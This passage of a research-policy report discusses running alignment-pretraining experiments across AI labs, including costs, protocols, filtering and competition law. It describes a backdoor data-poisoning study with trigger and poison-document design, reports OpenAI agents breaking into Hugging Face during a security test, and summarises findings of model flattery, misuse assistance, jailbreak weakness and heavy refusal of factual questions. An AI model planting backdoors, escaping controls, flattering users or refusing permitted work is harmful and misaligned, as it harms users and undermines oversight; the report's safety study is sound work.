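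Reuse has a statistical cost, though. If k studies each train one new model and compare it with the same released baseline, the average of their measured effects has a standard error of

σ × √(1 + 1/k)

where σ is again the standard deviation across seeds. If each study trained its own baseline, the standard error would be σ × √(2/k). For eight studies, the figures are 1.06σ and 0.5σ. A baseline that scored badly by chance would make all eight interventions look better than they are, and no number of further studies would correct this. Comparisons between two of the new models aren't affected, because the baseline drops out.

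The remedy is to release the baseline with several seeds. With three seeds, the standard error for eight studies falls to about 0.68σ. The two extra baseline runs would cost about $110,000, which is a lot for one group to spend but little if eight groups use them. Tice and colleagues already rely on shared repeats in a looser way. Part of their evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds comes from PolyPythias, a study of fifty pretraining runs by other researchers.

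Much of the documented reuse so far involves people who worked on the original releases. O'Brien worked on both 6.9-billion-parameter suites, and several members of the SafeLM team later used its data to study when safety interventions should begin. The clearest example of reuse by an unrelated group is OpenAI, which used the alignment documents but not the models. Tice and colleagues also write that they didn't have to build a training system or collect web pages themselves because EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI and others had released open training software and corpora. People who worked on a release know its quirks, so good documentation probably matters more to everyone else than one would guess from these examples.

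### Larger open models as hosts

A group that needs a more capable model can start with someone else's base model and add its own documents late in training. For a control, it can give a second copy the same training without those documents. Geodesic Research does this with Nemotron 3 Super, the 120-billion-parameter model described earlier. According to O'Brien, who works there, his team trains the model on general midtraining text, then synthetic documents, then example conversations. The resulting model acts on what it learned from the documents and is as capable as a version trained without them. He warns that this takes more computing and effort than the light fine-tuning many safety researchers use, and that feedback is slower.

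He also points out two problems with less open models. When a developer doesn't publish its training data, nobody else can repeat exactly the same text during later training, although Common Crawl is a reasonable substitute. Some developers also release no base model. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, for example, are available only after post-training, so researchers can only add documents to a finished assistant, which is a different experiment from adding them before post-training.

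Olmo 3 avoids both problems because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and models from each stage. At the chip speed used in this report, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version would cost up to $2.7 million in chip rental, and training it on another 1 billion tokens of documents would cost less than $500. Repeating its midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens would cost about $46,000, almost as much as pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model. That may still be worth it for a researcher who wants a model without the assistant-like material in Olmo's midtraining text.

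Other candidates are Marin, a Stanford project that develops models in public, and Apertus, a Swiss model with unusually good documentation. O'Brien recommends the technical reports from the Allen Institute, EleutherAI, Marin and Nvidia to researchers who want to learn how developers train models in practice.

Open data lets researchers see what a host was trained on but not remove it from the model, so experiments that must begin early in training still require a new pretraining run. Hosts also differ in ways that affect safety experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes models and data. O'Brien notes that future models will be trained on detailed accounts of this unless developers filter them out. A newer host may therefore have learned more than an older one about how AI systems escape controls,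 which could explain a difference in their behaviour. Running the same late addition on several hosts, each with its own control, partly solves this problem, because an effect that appears in all of them is unlikely to depend on one developer's corpus.

The largest open models are harder to use. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them on each token. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, puts the file size at about 5.6 terabytes. Just holding the weights in memory takes 70 H100s, and full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory.

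Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence is not a major obstacle to research. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it permits modification, fine-tuning and redistribution, with conditions for very widely used products and for companies that earn more than $20 million a year by offering the model as a service. But the model has already had very extensive post-training, so it has the same drawback as GPT-OSS.

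### Why filtering alone does not secure an open model

Kyle O'Brien became more pessimistic about filtering in late 2026. He now thinks *Deep Ignorance* made filtering seem like better protection for open-weight models than it is, because attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. In his view, a robust method would have to stop a model from later learning the dangerous subject or reasoning about it, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

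O'Brien's view of the threat has changed, but the experiments haven't, and the original account by O'Brien and colleagues already acknowledged both weaknesses. In 2025 he thought a model with a search tool offered little to an attacker who could read the same documents. Since then he has found that AI agents speed up his own programming enormously, although he already knows how to program. An attacker who can find the right papers might benefit from a capable model in the same way.

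Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model could work out the filtered-out knowledge from general science. The released suites can't settle this, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters is poor at such reasoning with or without data filtering.

O'Brien's reassessment drew several replies. One reader had seen little sign of companies treating filtering as a complete solution and asked which ones did. Another had become more optimistic about filtering. A third argued that the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a stronger one. O'Brien answered that Kimi K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss. The third reader replied that the weights, which were not yet public, might be weaker than the model Moonshot was demonstrating. Outsiders can now check this by running the same tests on the weights and on Moonshot's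 service.

Unlike the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, Moonshot's was applied only after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model becoming better at hacking as post-training increased. It blamed security material in the midtraining text and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and left both out when training the version it released. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* also reports that the removal took place at those two stages. The base model had presumably already learned a good deal about computer security from its pretraining text, so the result is weak evidence about filtering from the start.

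Moonshot's internal test requires an agent to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0 percent. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that nobody had independently verified these results and that the released model still did better than Kimi K3.

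The difference may also be less certain than it looks. In the scores that IT之家 reproduces, a DeepSeek model reached 85.7 percent on the same test and GLM-5.3 reached 57.1 percent. After rounding, all four scores are whole multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released version solved 17, a difference that could easily come from variation between runs. Filtering may also work less well for security than for virology, because security skills overlap with ordinary programming, which Moonshot kept.

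Moonshot doesn't claim that K3.1 Pro is safe. It says it aims to avoid releasing weights that are better at hacking than any existing model, and its figures on ExploitBench, a public test, support this. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, compared with 83 for Claude Fable 5.1, 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. But ExploitBench has only 41 tasks. When NIST, the American standards agency, assessed hacking ability, it gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because K3's estimate came only from ExploitBench.

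Outsiders would need a model trained without the filter to check what the filter did, but releasing that model would give everyone the abilities Moonshot wanted to remove. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their unfiltered control because a model of that size poses little danger. The developer of a frontier model would have to keep the control on its own servers and let trusted evaluators test both versions there. The evaluators could compare the two on a larger set of tasks, fine-tune both on the material the filter removed, and measure how much of the gap between them remains.

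## Arranging an experiment across several labs

Testing Moonshot's two versions on its own servers would show what the filter did at one company, but other developers would not know whether a similar change would work with their own data and training methods. To find out, several labs could run the same protocol on their own models, pay jointly for a large run, or hand the training to a neutral body. A single lab could also add an experimental arm to a run it has already scheduled, using documents that others supply.

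### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who pays | What a lab reveals | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same protocol at every lab | Each lab, for its own arms | The gap between its arms | Whether the effect recurs with different corpora, networks and post-training |
| Pooled compute | The labs jointly | Little, if the corpus and code are public | The effect in one larger model, or in more seeds of a smaller one |
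| Neutral body | A government, donors or the labs | Nothing to rivals, though the body may see private text | The effect under one recipe, measured by someone with no product to sell |
| Added arm | The lab that owns the run | What it chooses to publish | The effect under a commercial recipe, at one lab and usually with one seed |

When several labs run the same protocol, each uses about as much compute as it would alone, but it also gets the others' results. If the participants share results among themselves before publishing, a lab that stays out has to wait for them, which makes free riding less tempting. Each lab can report how much the documents changed its model without describing the rest of its corpus. Scores for general ability are more sensitive because rivals can use them to judge how strong an unreleased model is, so a lab may prefer to report only the difference between arms.

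Doubling both a model's parameters and its training text quadruples the cost, so three labs that pool compute equally can afford a model only √3, or about 1.7, times as large as one lab could. For the same money they could train three seeds at the original size, which is often the better choice. Pooling makes most sense when a run has a minimum useful size and no lab will pay for it alone.

The labs would also have to agree on one network, corpus and training code, probably public ones. If they divide the runs, each lab should train every arm once, so that a difference in software between labs can't be mistaken for an effect of the documents.

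A neutral body could train on private text from several labs without showing any lab's text to the others. Anthropic has already trusted the UK AI Security Institute with an unreleased model. In November 2025 the institute published results from alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. To train models, the neutral body would need many more chips than testing required, and people who know how to run them. Its training recipe would also probably lag behind those of the labs.

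A lab that adds an experimental arm to a scheduled run can use the scheduled run as its control. A full extra arm is expensive at frontier scale, so adding one to midtraining, or to the smaller trial runs that come before a large run, is more practical. OpenAI's midtraining study was close to this arrangement: an outside group had written the documents, and OpenAI supplied the model. The weakness is that the lab controls everything. It can drop the arm when chips run short, and nobody will notice if it doesn't publish a result unless it announced the experiment beforehand.

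### The data-poisoning study

The best-documented precedent for joint pretraining work is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes documents in the hope that a developer will train on them and the model will learn a hidden behaviour. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training corpus, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

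The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for random text. They compared the model's output for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

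They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

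At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The number needed is therefore between 100 and 250 at all four sizes and varies by a factor of at most 2.5. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the text, the number would have risen about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Training curves published by Anthropic suggest that larger models may need slightly fewer documents. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 of them, and the smallest model after 150 to 250.

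By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the chip speed that Tice and colleagues achieved, that is 220,000 H100-hours, or $600,000 at $2.74 an hour. The nine largest models account for almost three quarters of the total. The design saved compute because each model served as its own control. Models in a study of aligned documents can't be their own controls, because the documents are meant to change behaviour everywhere, not just after a trigger.

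The three organisations divided the work. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72 training runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly, of the UK AI Security Institute, did most of the experiments on existing models. In one set, she resumed training from the halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, she fine-tuned Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The hypothesis came from earlier experiments by Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute.

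The Pythia runs used Baskerville, a publicly funded computer in Birmingham. In their acknowledgements, the researchers also thank Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, but don't say where the 72 models were trained. Anthropic may well have supplied the chips for that training, since its researcher ran it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls its experiment the largest study of data poisoning to date. But only one frontier lab took part, and nobody repeated the protocol at a second one. It is also unclear whether the result holds for models above 13 billion parameters, for more harmful behaviour, or after realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples.

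Poisoning was probably an easier subject to cooperate on because it is a threat from outsiders, so a bad result doesn't embarrass any particular company. The researchers could also use public text.

Their result also raises a question about dose for any joint test of aligned documents. If the number of documents matters more than their share, fixing the share at 1 percent gives larger models a stronger dose. The effect could then seem to grow with model size when only the dose had grown. Tice and colleagues leave the question of whether a fixed quantity is enough to future work.

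### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models through the public API. The cooperation involved no shared training. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings, then published on the same day in August.

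For Anthropic's part of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a version of Claude Opus 4 to invent difficult situations for the tested models and play the other characters. Another copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

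OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. The models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and they declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in the factual accuracy tests.

Neither company claimed that its numbers allowed exact comparisons. Anthropic couldn't run its software on o3-pro or use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. For one test, OpenAI replayed attacks developed against its own models, and these could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. The two sets of tests also gave different impressions of o4-mini. It resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models in OpenAI's tests, but Bowman and colleagues list it among the models that cooperated too readily with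 misuse. Both findings may be correct, since the tests differed, but together they don't produce a ranking. OpenAI concluded that standard test software would make such exercises easier and that government institutes could help provide it.

The exercise probably cost each company little beyond staff time, and neither had to disclose how it trained its models. Because neither company changed a model's training, the exercise couldn't show why o3 behaved better than GPT-4.1. A joint pretraining experiment could still use the same kind of access. Each lab would host the models it trained for the experiment on its own servers and let the others test them through an interface.

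### Public compute and philanthropic money

Geodesic Research has access to Isambard-AI, a cluster of about 5,000 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. Geodesic's advisers are Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Korbak was first author of the 2023 study of human preferences in pretraining, and Turner's writing on self-fulfilling misalignment helped inspire the alignment pretraining study.

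According to Geodesic Research, the advisers describe the threats that concern them and their colleagues, and help it design experiments persuasive enough for a lab to study in-house. They don't give it non-public information. The labs therefore contribute a little staff time and reveal almost nothing, but a lab that wants to know whether a result holds for its own models has to rerun the experiment. In its funding request, Geodesic Research named poor coordination with labs as one of two likely causes of failure. Labs might never adopt its methods, or might change their training so much that its results no longer applied.

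The table lists the public and philanthropic support behind this work, along with a larger British programme for alignment research.

| Source | What it provides | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Isambard-AI | About 5,000 GH200s, shared with many other users |
| UK AI Security Institute | H100 time for Geodesic in early 2026 | About $500,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier project grant to Geodesic's founders | $124,660 |
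| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Earlier project grant to the same founders | $210,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | Larger grant to Geodesic, including compute | Not stated; final details were pending at the announcement |
| AISTOF, a fund for AI safety | Seed money that let Geodesic hire two people | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | Grants for research on alignment and control | More than £15 million |

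The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and donors. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, reported that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, and the project needed £13 to £17 million more to fund them. A joint pretraining experiment would therefore have to compete with many other good proposals for the project's money.

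Of the sources in the table, Isambard-AI is the closest to a public facility for pretraining experiments. The draft programme of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute that ranges from daily coding to large training jobs. The programme also includes UK-LLM, which has trained language models on British public computers since 2023. UK-LLM's Welsh model started from one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, so it is better evidence for continued pretraining on public machines than for training from scratch.

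Another talk in the programme covers trusted research environments on Isambard-AI, which keep different users' network traffic separate. A neutral body might use such an environment to train on text that a lab won't show its rivals. It is much less certain that a frontier lab would send its corpus to a shared public machine, and using a public corpus would avoid the problem.

### A specimen protocol

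The experiment would test aligned documents at three labs, using the same protocol at each. A neutral coordinator would write the documents and run the tests.

- The coordinator generates 5.5 billion tokens of documents in which an AI behaves well under pressure and explains its reasons. It uses the same language models and formats to generate 5.5 billion tokens on an unrelated subject, such as the restoration of old buildings.
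- Each lab trains models with 0.4, 1.7 and 6.9 billion parameters on 80 tokens per parameter, using its own network design and corpus. It first removes any copies of the test questions and of alignment documents from earlier experiments.
- Each size has three arms. The control reads only the lab's ordinary text. In the other two, aligned or unrelated documents replace a random 1 percent of that text, spread evenly through training.
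- The lab trains three seeds of every arm at the two smaller sizes and one seed at the largest.
- At 1.7 billion parameters, the lab trains an additional arm with only 340 million tokens of aligned documents, the same amount as the smallest model reads.
- Every model goes through the lab's usual fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on technical tasks, without any reward for safe behaviour. The reinforcement learning takes about a fifth as much compute as the earlier stages.
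- The coordinator tests each model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which arm it belongs to. The tests cover situations absent from the documents and include a harmless version of each task with tools.
- Before training starts, each lab and the coordinator register their predictions and the exact calculations they will use to compare the arms.

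The unrelated documents separate the effect of the subject from the effect of adding machine-written text. This matters most for general ability, because the small loss that Tice and colleagues measured might have come from adding any synthetic text. If both kinds of document lower the scores equally, improving how the documents are written may remedy the loss.

This control can't show whether the AI in the documents has to behave well for the documents to work. In OpenAI's midtraining results, documents about misaligned AI often worked about as well as documents about aligned AI. That is a reason to add a fourth arm, in which the AI faces the same scenarios but makes the opposite choices. This arm would cost each lab about $100,000 more.

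The extra arm at 1.7 billion parameters tests whether a smaller quantity of text is enough at that size. If it reduces misaligned choices as much as the full 1 percent does, later experiments can use far less text. If it does clearly worse, a protocol with a fixed share is safer. Repeating this comparison at the largest size would be more informative, but it would take another full run at every lab.

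Predictions have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A lab might register that aligned documents will reduce misaligned choices by 20 percentage points in the 6.9-billion-parameter base model and by 8 points after reinforcement learning, with a range for each. It would then update the prediction after the two smaller sizes were finished and before anyone tested the largest. Comparing the updated predictions with the results would show how well small runs predict larger ones, which is useful to know even if the documents don't reduce misalignment. A lab that wants to keep its predictions private until the end can publish a hash of the file when it registers them, so it can later prove that it didn't change them.

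Registration also makes unpublished results visible. If three labs register the experiment and two report, readers know that one is missing.

### The cost for three participants

Training one model, including reinforcement learning, takes about 24,000 H100-hours at the largest size, 1,500 at the middle size and 94 at the smallest. Each lab trains 24 models, which takes about 91,000 hours, or 104,000 after adding 15 percent for failed runs. This would take 17 days on 256 chips.

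The table is in thousands of dollars and uses the same prices as the earlier budgets. Staff costs are based on two researchers at each lab and three at the coordinating body working for six months, all paid at the rate in Geodesic's funding request.

| Cost | Each lab | Three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with reinforcement learning | 249 | 747 |
| Failed runs | 37 | 112 |
| Evaluation | 11 | 32 |
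| Researchers at the labs | 220 | 660 |
| Synthetic documents, shared equally | 18 | 55 |
| Coordinating team, shared equally | 110 | 330 |
| Total | 645 | 1,936 |

Frontier labs pay their researchers several times as much as a small non-profit does, so staff would be by far the largest cost. Senior researchers' time may also be harder to get than the chips. A donor could pay for the coordinating team and the documents for about $385,000, leaving the labs to cover only their own work. The whole experiment would cost roughly a tenth of the Alignment Project's £15 million.

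If the labs couldn't supply chips, a neutral body could run all three sets of models on Isambard-AI. Assuming a GH200 is about as fast as an H100, the work would occupy the entire machine for 2.6 days or a tenth of it for 26 days. But the models would then probably use public corpora and recipes, so the experiment would show far less about the labs' own methods.

These costs are too low for free riding to be much of an obstacle. It would become an obstacle if the labs wanted a fourth size at 1 percent of frontier compute. Three arms at that size would cost each lab about $36 million in chip rental, not counting reinforcement learning. The labs could agree in advance to train models at this size only if the smaller models gave consistent results. They could then pool their money for a single pair of arms, which would cost each lab about $8 million.

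### Whether the labs' models differ too much

One objection is that the labs' models differ too much for their results to be combined. They have different training text, network designs and post-training, so an average across them may not describe any one model. The cross-evaluation also showed how hard it is to give even two companies' models the same test.

The problem is smaller when each lab compares its own arms. OpenAI and Anthropic compared one company's model with the other's, so every difference between the companies affected the result. In the protocol, each lab subtracts its own control's score from the scores of its other arms, which removes anything that raises or lowers all of its arms equally. Researchers would combine these gaps across labs, not the raw scores.

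Before they see the results, the labs should decide whether to compare reductions in percentage points or as proportions, because the choice could determine whether they appear to agree. Suppose that documents reduce misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent at one lab and from 15 to 3 percent at another. The reductions are 36 and 12 percentage points, but both labs cut the rate by four fifths.

The size of the effect may still vary from lab to lab. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between labs, and σ the standard deviation of a score between seeds, as before. With L labs and n seeds per arm at each, the average gap has a standard error of

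√((τ² + 2σ²/n) / L)

When labs differ, adding another lab reduces the standard error more than repeating runs at the same ones. If σ is 3 points and τ is 5, three labs with one seed per arm get a standard error of 3.8 points. Using three seeds per arm at each lab reduces it only to 3.2, while using six labs with one seed per arm reduces it to 2.7 with fewer runs.

Three labs are too few for a precise average. If they measured gaps of 20, 24 and 31 points, the average would be 25, but the 95 percent confidence interval for labs in general would run from about 11 to 39. Three results give such an uncertain estimate of the spread between labs that the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual two. Agreement on the direction of the effect is also fairly weak evidence on its own, because all three gaps would favour a useless intervention by chance one time in eight.

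The objection therefore holds for precise averages, but the individual results may be more useful to a developer deciding whether to adopt the documents. Three large reductions under three different recipes would be a good reason to try the method. If it failed at one lab, the others would know that its success depends on something in the recipe, but they couldn't identify what, because three labs differ in too many ways.

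To help explain any disagreement between their results, each lab could also train the smallest model size on the same public corpus with the same open code, for less than $3,000. If the labs' results agreed for these shared models but not for their own models, the cause would probably be their private data or methods. If the results for the shared models differed by more than the variation between seeds, the labs should look for a mistake in how one of them ran the protocol.

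## Settling confidentiality, competition law and publication

Labs that get different results need to know something about each other's data and training to explain the difference, and that is the information they least want to reveal. Before the first run starts, a joint project has to settle what each lab will disclose. It also has to settle who holds the results, what to publish, and how to check that each lab reported its results accurately. Because the participants are rivals, their lawyers will also raise competition law.

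### What each lab discloses

A lab can take part without describing its data mixture if it reports only differences between the arms of its own experiment. Suppose its control model chooses the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, and its model trained with aligned documents does so 9 percent of the time. The lab reports a reduction of 36 percentage points, with a standard error, and withholds both scores. Its rivals learn that the documents worked, but almost nothing about how good the lab's models are or what else is in their training text.

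A lab can easily reveal the hidden scores by accident. If it reports that the documents cut the rate by 36 points and also that they cut it by 80 percent, anyone can divide 36 by 0.8 and get the control's score of 45. A lab that wants to protect its baseline has to report results only in points or only in proportions. If it later sells the model from one arm, outsiders can test that model and work out the control's score from the reported difference.

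Reporting only gaps also withholds information the other participants need. A 5-point reduction could be a fall from 6 to 1 percent, which nearly removes the behaviour, or from 45 to 40 percent, which barely changes it. A gap may be small because the lab's corpus already contained many stories about well-behaved AI, leaving little for the new documents to add. A bug in the control run could make the documents look far more effective than they are, and nobody outside the lab could detect it.

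One solution is for the labs to tell the coordinator more than they tell each other. The coordinator could also write a keyword list, like the one behind Tice and colleagues' filter, for each lab to run on its own corpus. The lab would report what share of its documents match, which describes the part of the mixture most likely to affect the result. For the three-lab protocol described earlier, the terms might look like this:

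| Information | What the coordinator gets | What the other labs and the public get |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between arms | Exact figure | Exact figure |
| Control's rate of misaligned choices | Exact figure | Below 10, 10 to 30, or above 30 percent |
| General ability | Scores for every arm | Difference between arms |
| Text about AI in the corpus | Share of matching documents | Below 5, 5 to 10, or above 10 percent |
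| Rest of the data mixture | Nothing | Nothing |
| Models | Access through an interface | Nothing |

### Who holds the results

If each lab held its own scores until the end, it could withdraw quietly after a disappointing result. The coordinator should therefore hold the raw scores, while the models stay on the labs' servers. The project agreement can let a lab leave at any time but require that any scores already measured stay in the joint analysis. Some labs may refuse that term. A weaker version would let a departing lab withdraw its scores, but require the coordinator to announce that the lab left and how many of its models had finished testing.

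All participants should also receive the combined results on the same day. Otherwise a lab that finishes early could learn from the others and adjust its remaining runs, which would spoil the comparison.

### What the project publishes, and when

Suppose six labs each test the same documents. Two measure a reduction of 12 points and four measure none. If three of the four null results stay private, readers see two successes and one failure.

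| | All six results | The three published results |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments that worked | One third | Two thirds |
| Average reduction | 4 points | 8 points |

A developer who needs a benefit of 6 points to justify using the method would adopt it based on the published evidence but reject it based on the full evidence. Other labs may also pay to repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere. At the earlier price of $24 million for two arms at 1 percent of frontier compute, repeating three unpublished failures would cost other labs $72 million that they could have avoided spending.

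Selective publication also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the documents reduce misaligned choices by 4 points at every lab, and each lab trains one seed per arm. If scores vary between seeds by 3 points, as before, the standard error of the gap between arms is about 4.2 points. Labs that publish only reductions of more than two standard errors will publish about one experiment in seven, with an average measured reduction of nearly 11 points. Even if each lab reports its results accurately, the published average will overstate the benefit by a factor of more than two and a half.

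Registering experiments in advance, as the three-lab protocol requires, limits the damage from unreported results. If six labs register and three report reductions of 12, 12 and 0 points, a cautious reader can count the missing three as zeros and get an average of 4. OpenAI's report on midtraining shows that a lab will sometimes publish a disappointing result voluntarily.

Labs might disclose more disappointing results if they could share them privately. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment about unpublished safety research, suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing a result with other labs more readily than publishing it, because sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. Private sharing would keep the labs from repeating each other's failures, but universities and smaller developers would still see a misleading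 literature.

The agreement should therefore set a publication date, perhaps 90 days after the last test. Each lab could have 30 of those days to remove confidential details, but not results, from the report. If an experiment uncovers a weakness that attackers could use immediately, the labs may need longer to fix it before publication, and the agreement can limit that delay too.

### Which methods to publish

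The main argument for publishing methods is that other developers can then use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that publishing safety techniques that competitors then adopt is part of the company's founding strategy. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, or test a method on a stronger model as OpenAI did with Tice and colleagues' documents.

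Some materials are better kept private. Labelled examples of hazardous text would help an attacker. Detailed recipes for making a model misaligned could help someone who wants to plant documents on the web, although developers need much the same information to defend against this. Published test questions can end up in the next pretraining corpus, so the coordinator can publish enough to explain the test and keep the rest for future experiments.

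None of these is a good reason to hide whether an experiment worked. The project can publish its design, the differences in results between arms, the number of runs and the method of generating documents, and give vetted researchers access to the hazardous materials. The hard cases are methods that improve safety and also make a model more attractive to customers, because a lab then has a commercial reason to call its secrecy a safety measure. Asking the coordinator to approve each restriction would make it harder for labs to do this.

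### Checking a participant's report

Because the coordinator tests the models itself, a lab can't invent a score. But the coordinator can't tell from a model's answers how the lab trained it. A lab might train five pairs of models and submit the pair with the largest gap. With a standard error of 4.2 points, that would overstate the benefit by about 5 points on average. An honest mistake, such as using a newer version of the corpus for one arm, is more likely than deliberate cheating.

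Finding either problem requires access to the lab's training records. The closest existing arrangement is to use embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei proposed this in September 2026 and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Amodei has since written that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

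The evaluators' job is to check safety practices, so a joint experiment would need the lab's permission to use them for a different purpose. They could count how many runs the lab started, compare the settings of the arms and confirm that the data files match hashes recorded before training. They could also repeat small parts of a run. If the lab saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, with the optimiser state and the order of the text, an evaluator could restart from some of them and see whether the training loss followed the recorded curve. If the lab had used the wrong text in 10 of the 100 segments, repeating 10 random segments would include at least one of the wrong ones about two times in three. Repeating 10 segments takes about 2,000 H100-hours, or $5,500, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Small numerical differences between runs are normal, so this check is better at finding a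 large substitution than a subtle one.

The evaluator would learn much more about the lab's data than the other participants are allowed to know. The evaluator should therefore report only whether the lab followed the protocol and should not work for a rival soon afterwards.

### Why competition law matters

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on and can restrict what they tell each other. A joint experiment needs regular contact between labs, and even a conversation about scheduling can reveal business plans. For example, a researcher who says the third seed must wait until March because the chips are busy has told competitors roughly when the next large run will happen. The labs might also agree not to use the new documents until all of them have finished testing, which could delay a product.

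In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge most genuine collaborations by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A plan to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable is much easier to defend than a plan to slow down together. A law on cooperative research protects joint projects, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

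Labs have found this uncertainty discouraging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside labs that working with competitors could attract regulators' attention, and notes that Anthropic has asked for official guidance. The agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of the labs' cooperation, says that the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and had not issued any some weeks after the comment period closed in May.

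American officials have been fairly encouraging about safety research. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing, reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. He mentioned a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the antitrust agencies said companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking the law. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the job, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

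Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by a business lobby, opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The participants in a joint experiment could request one before spending money on training.

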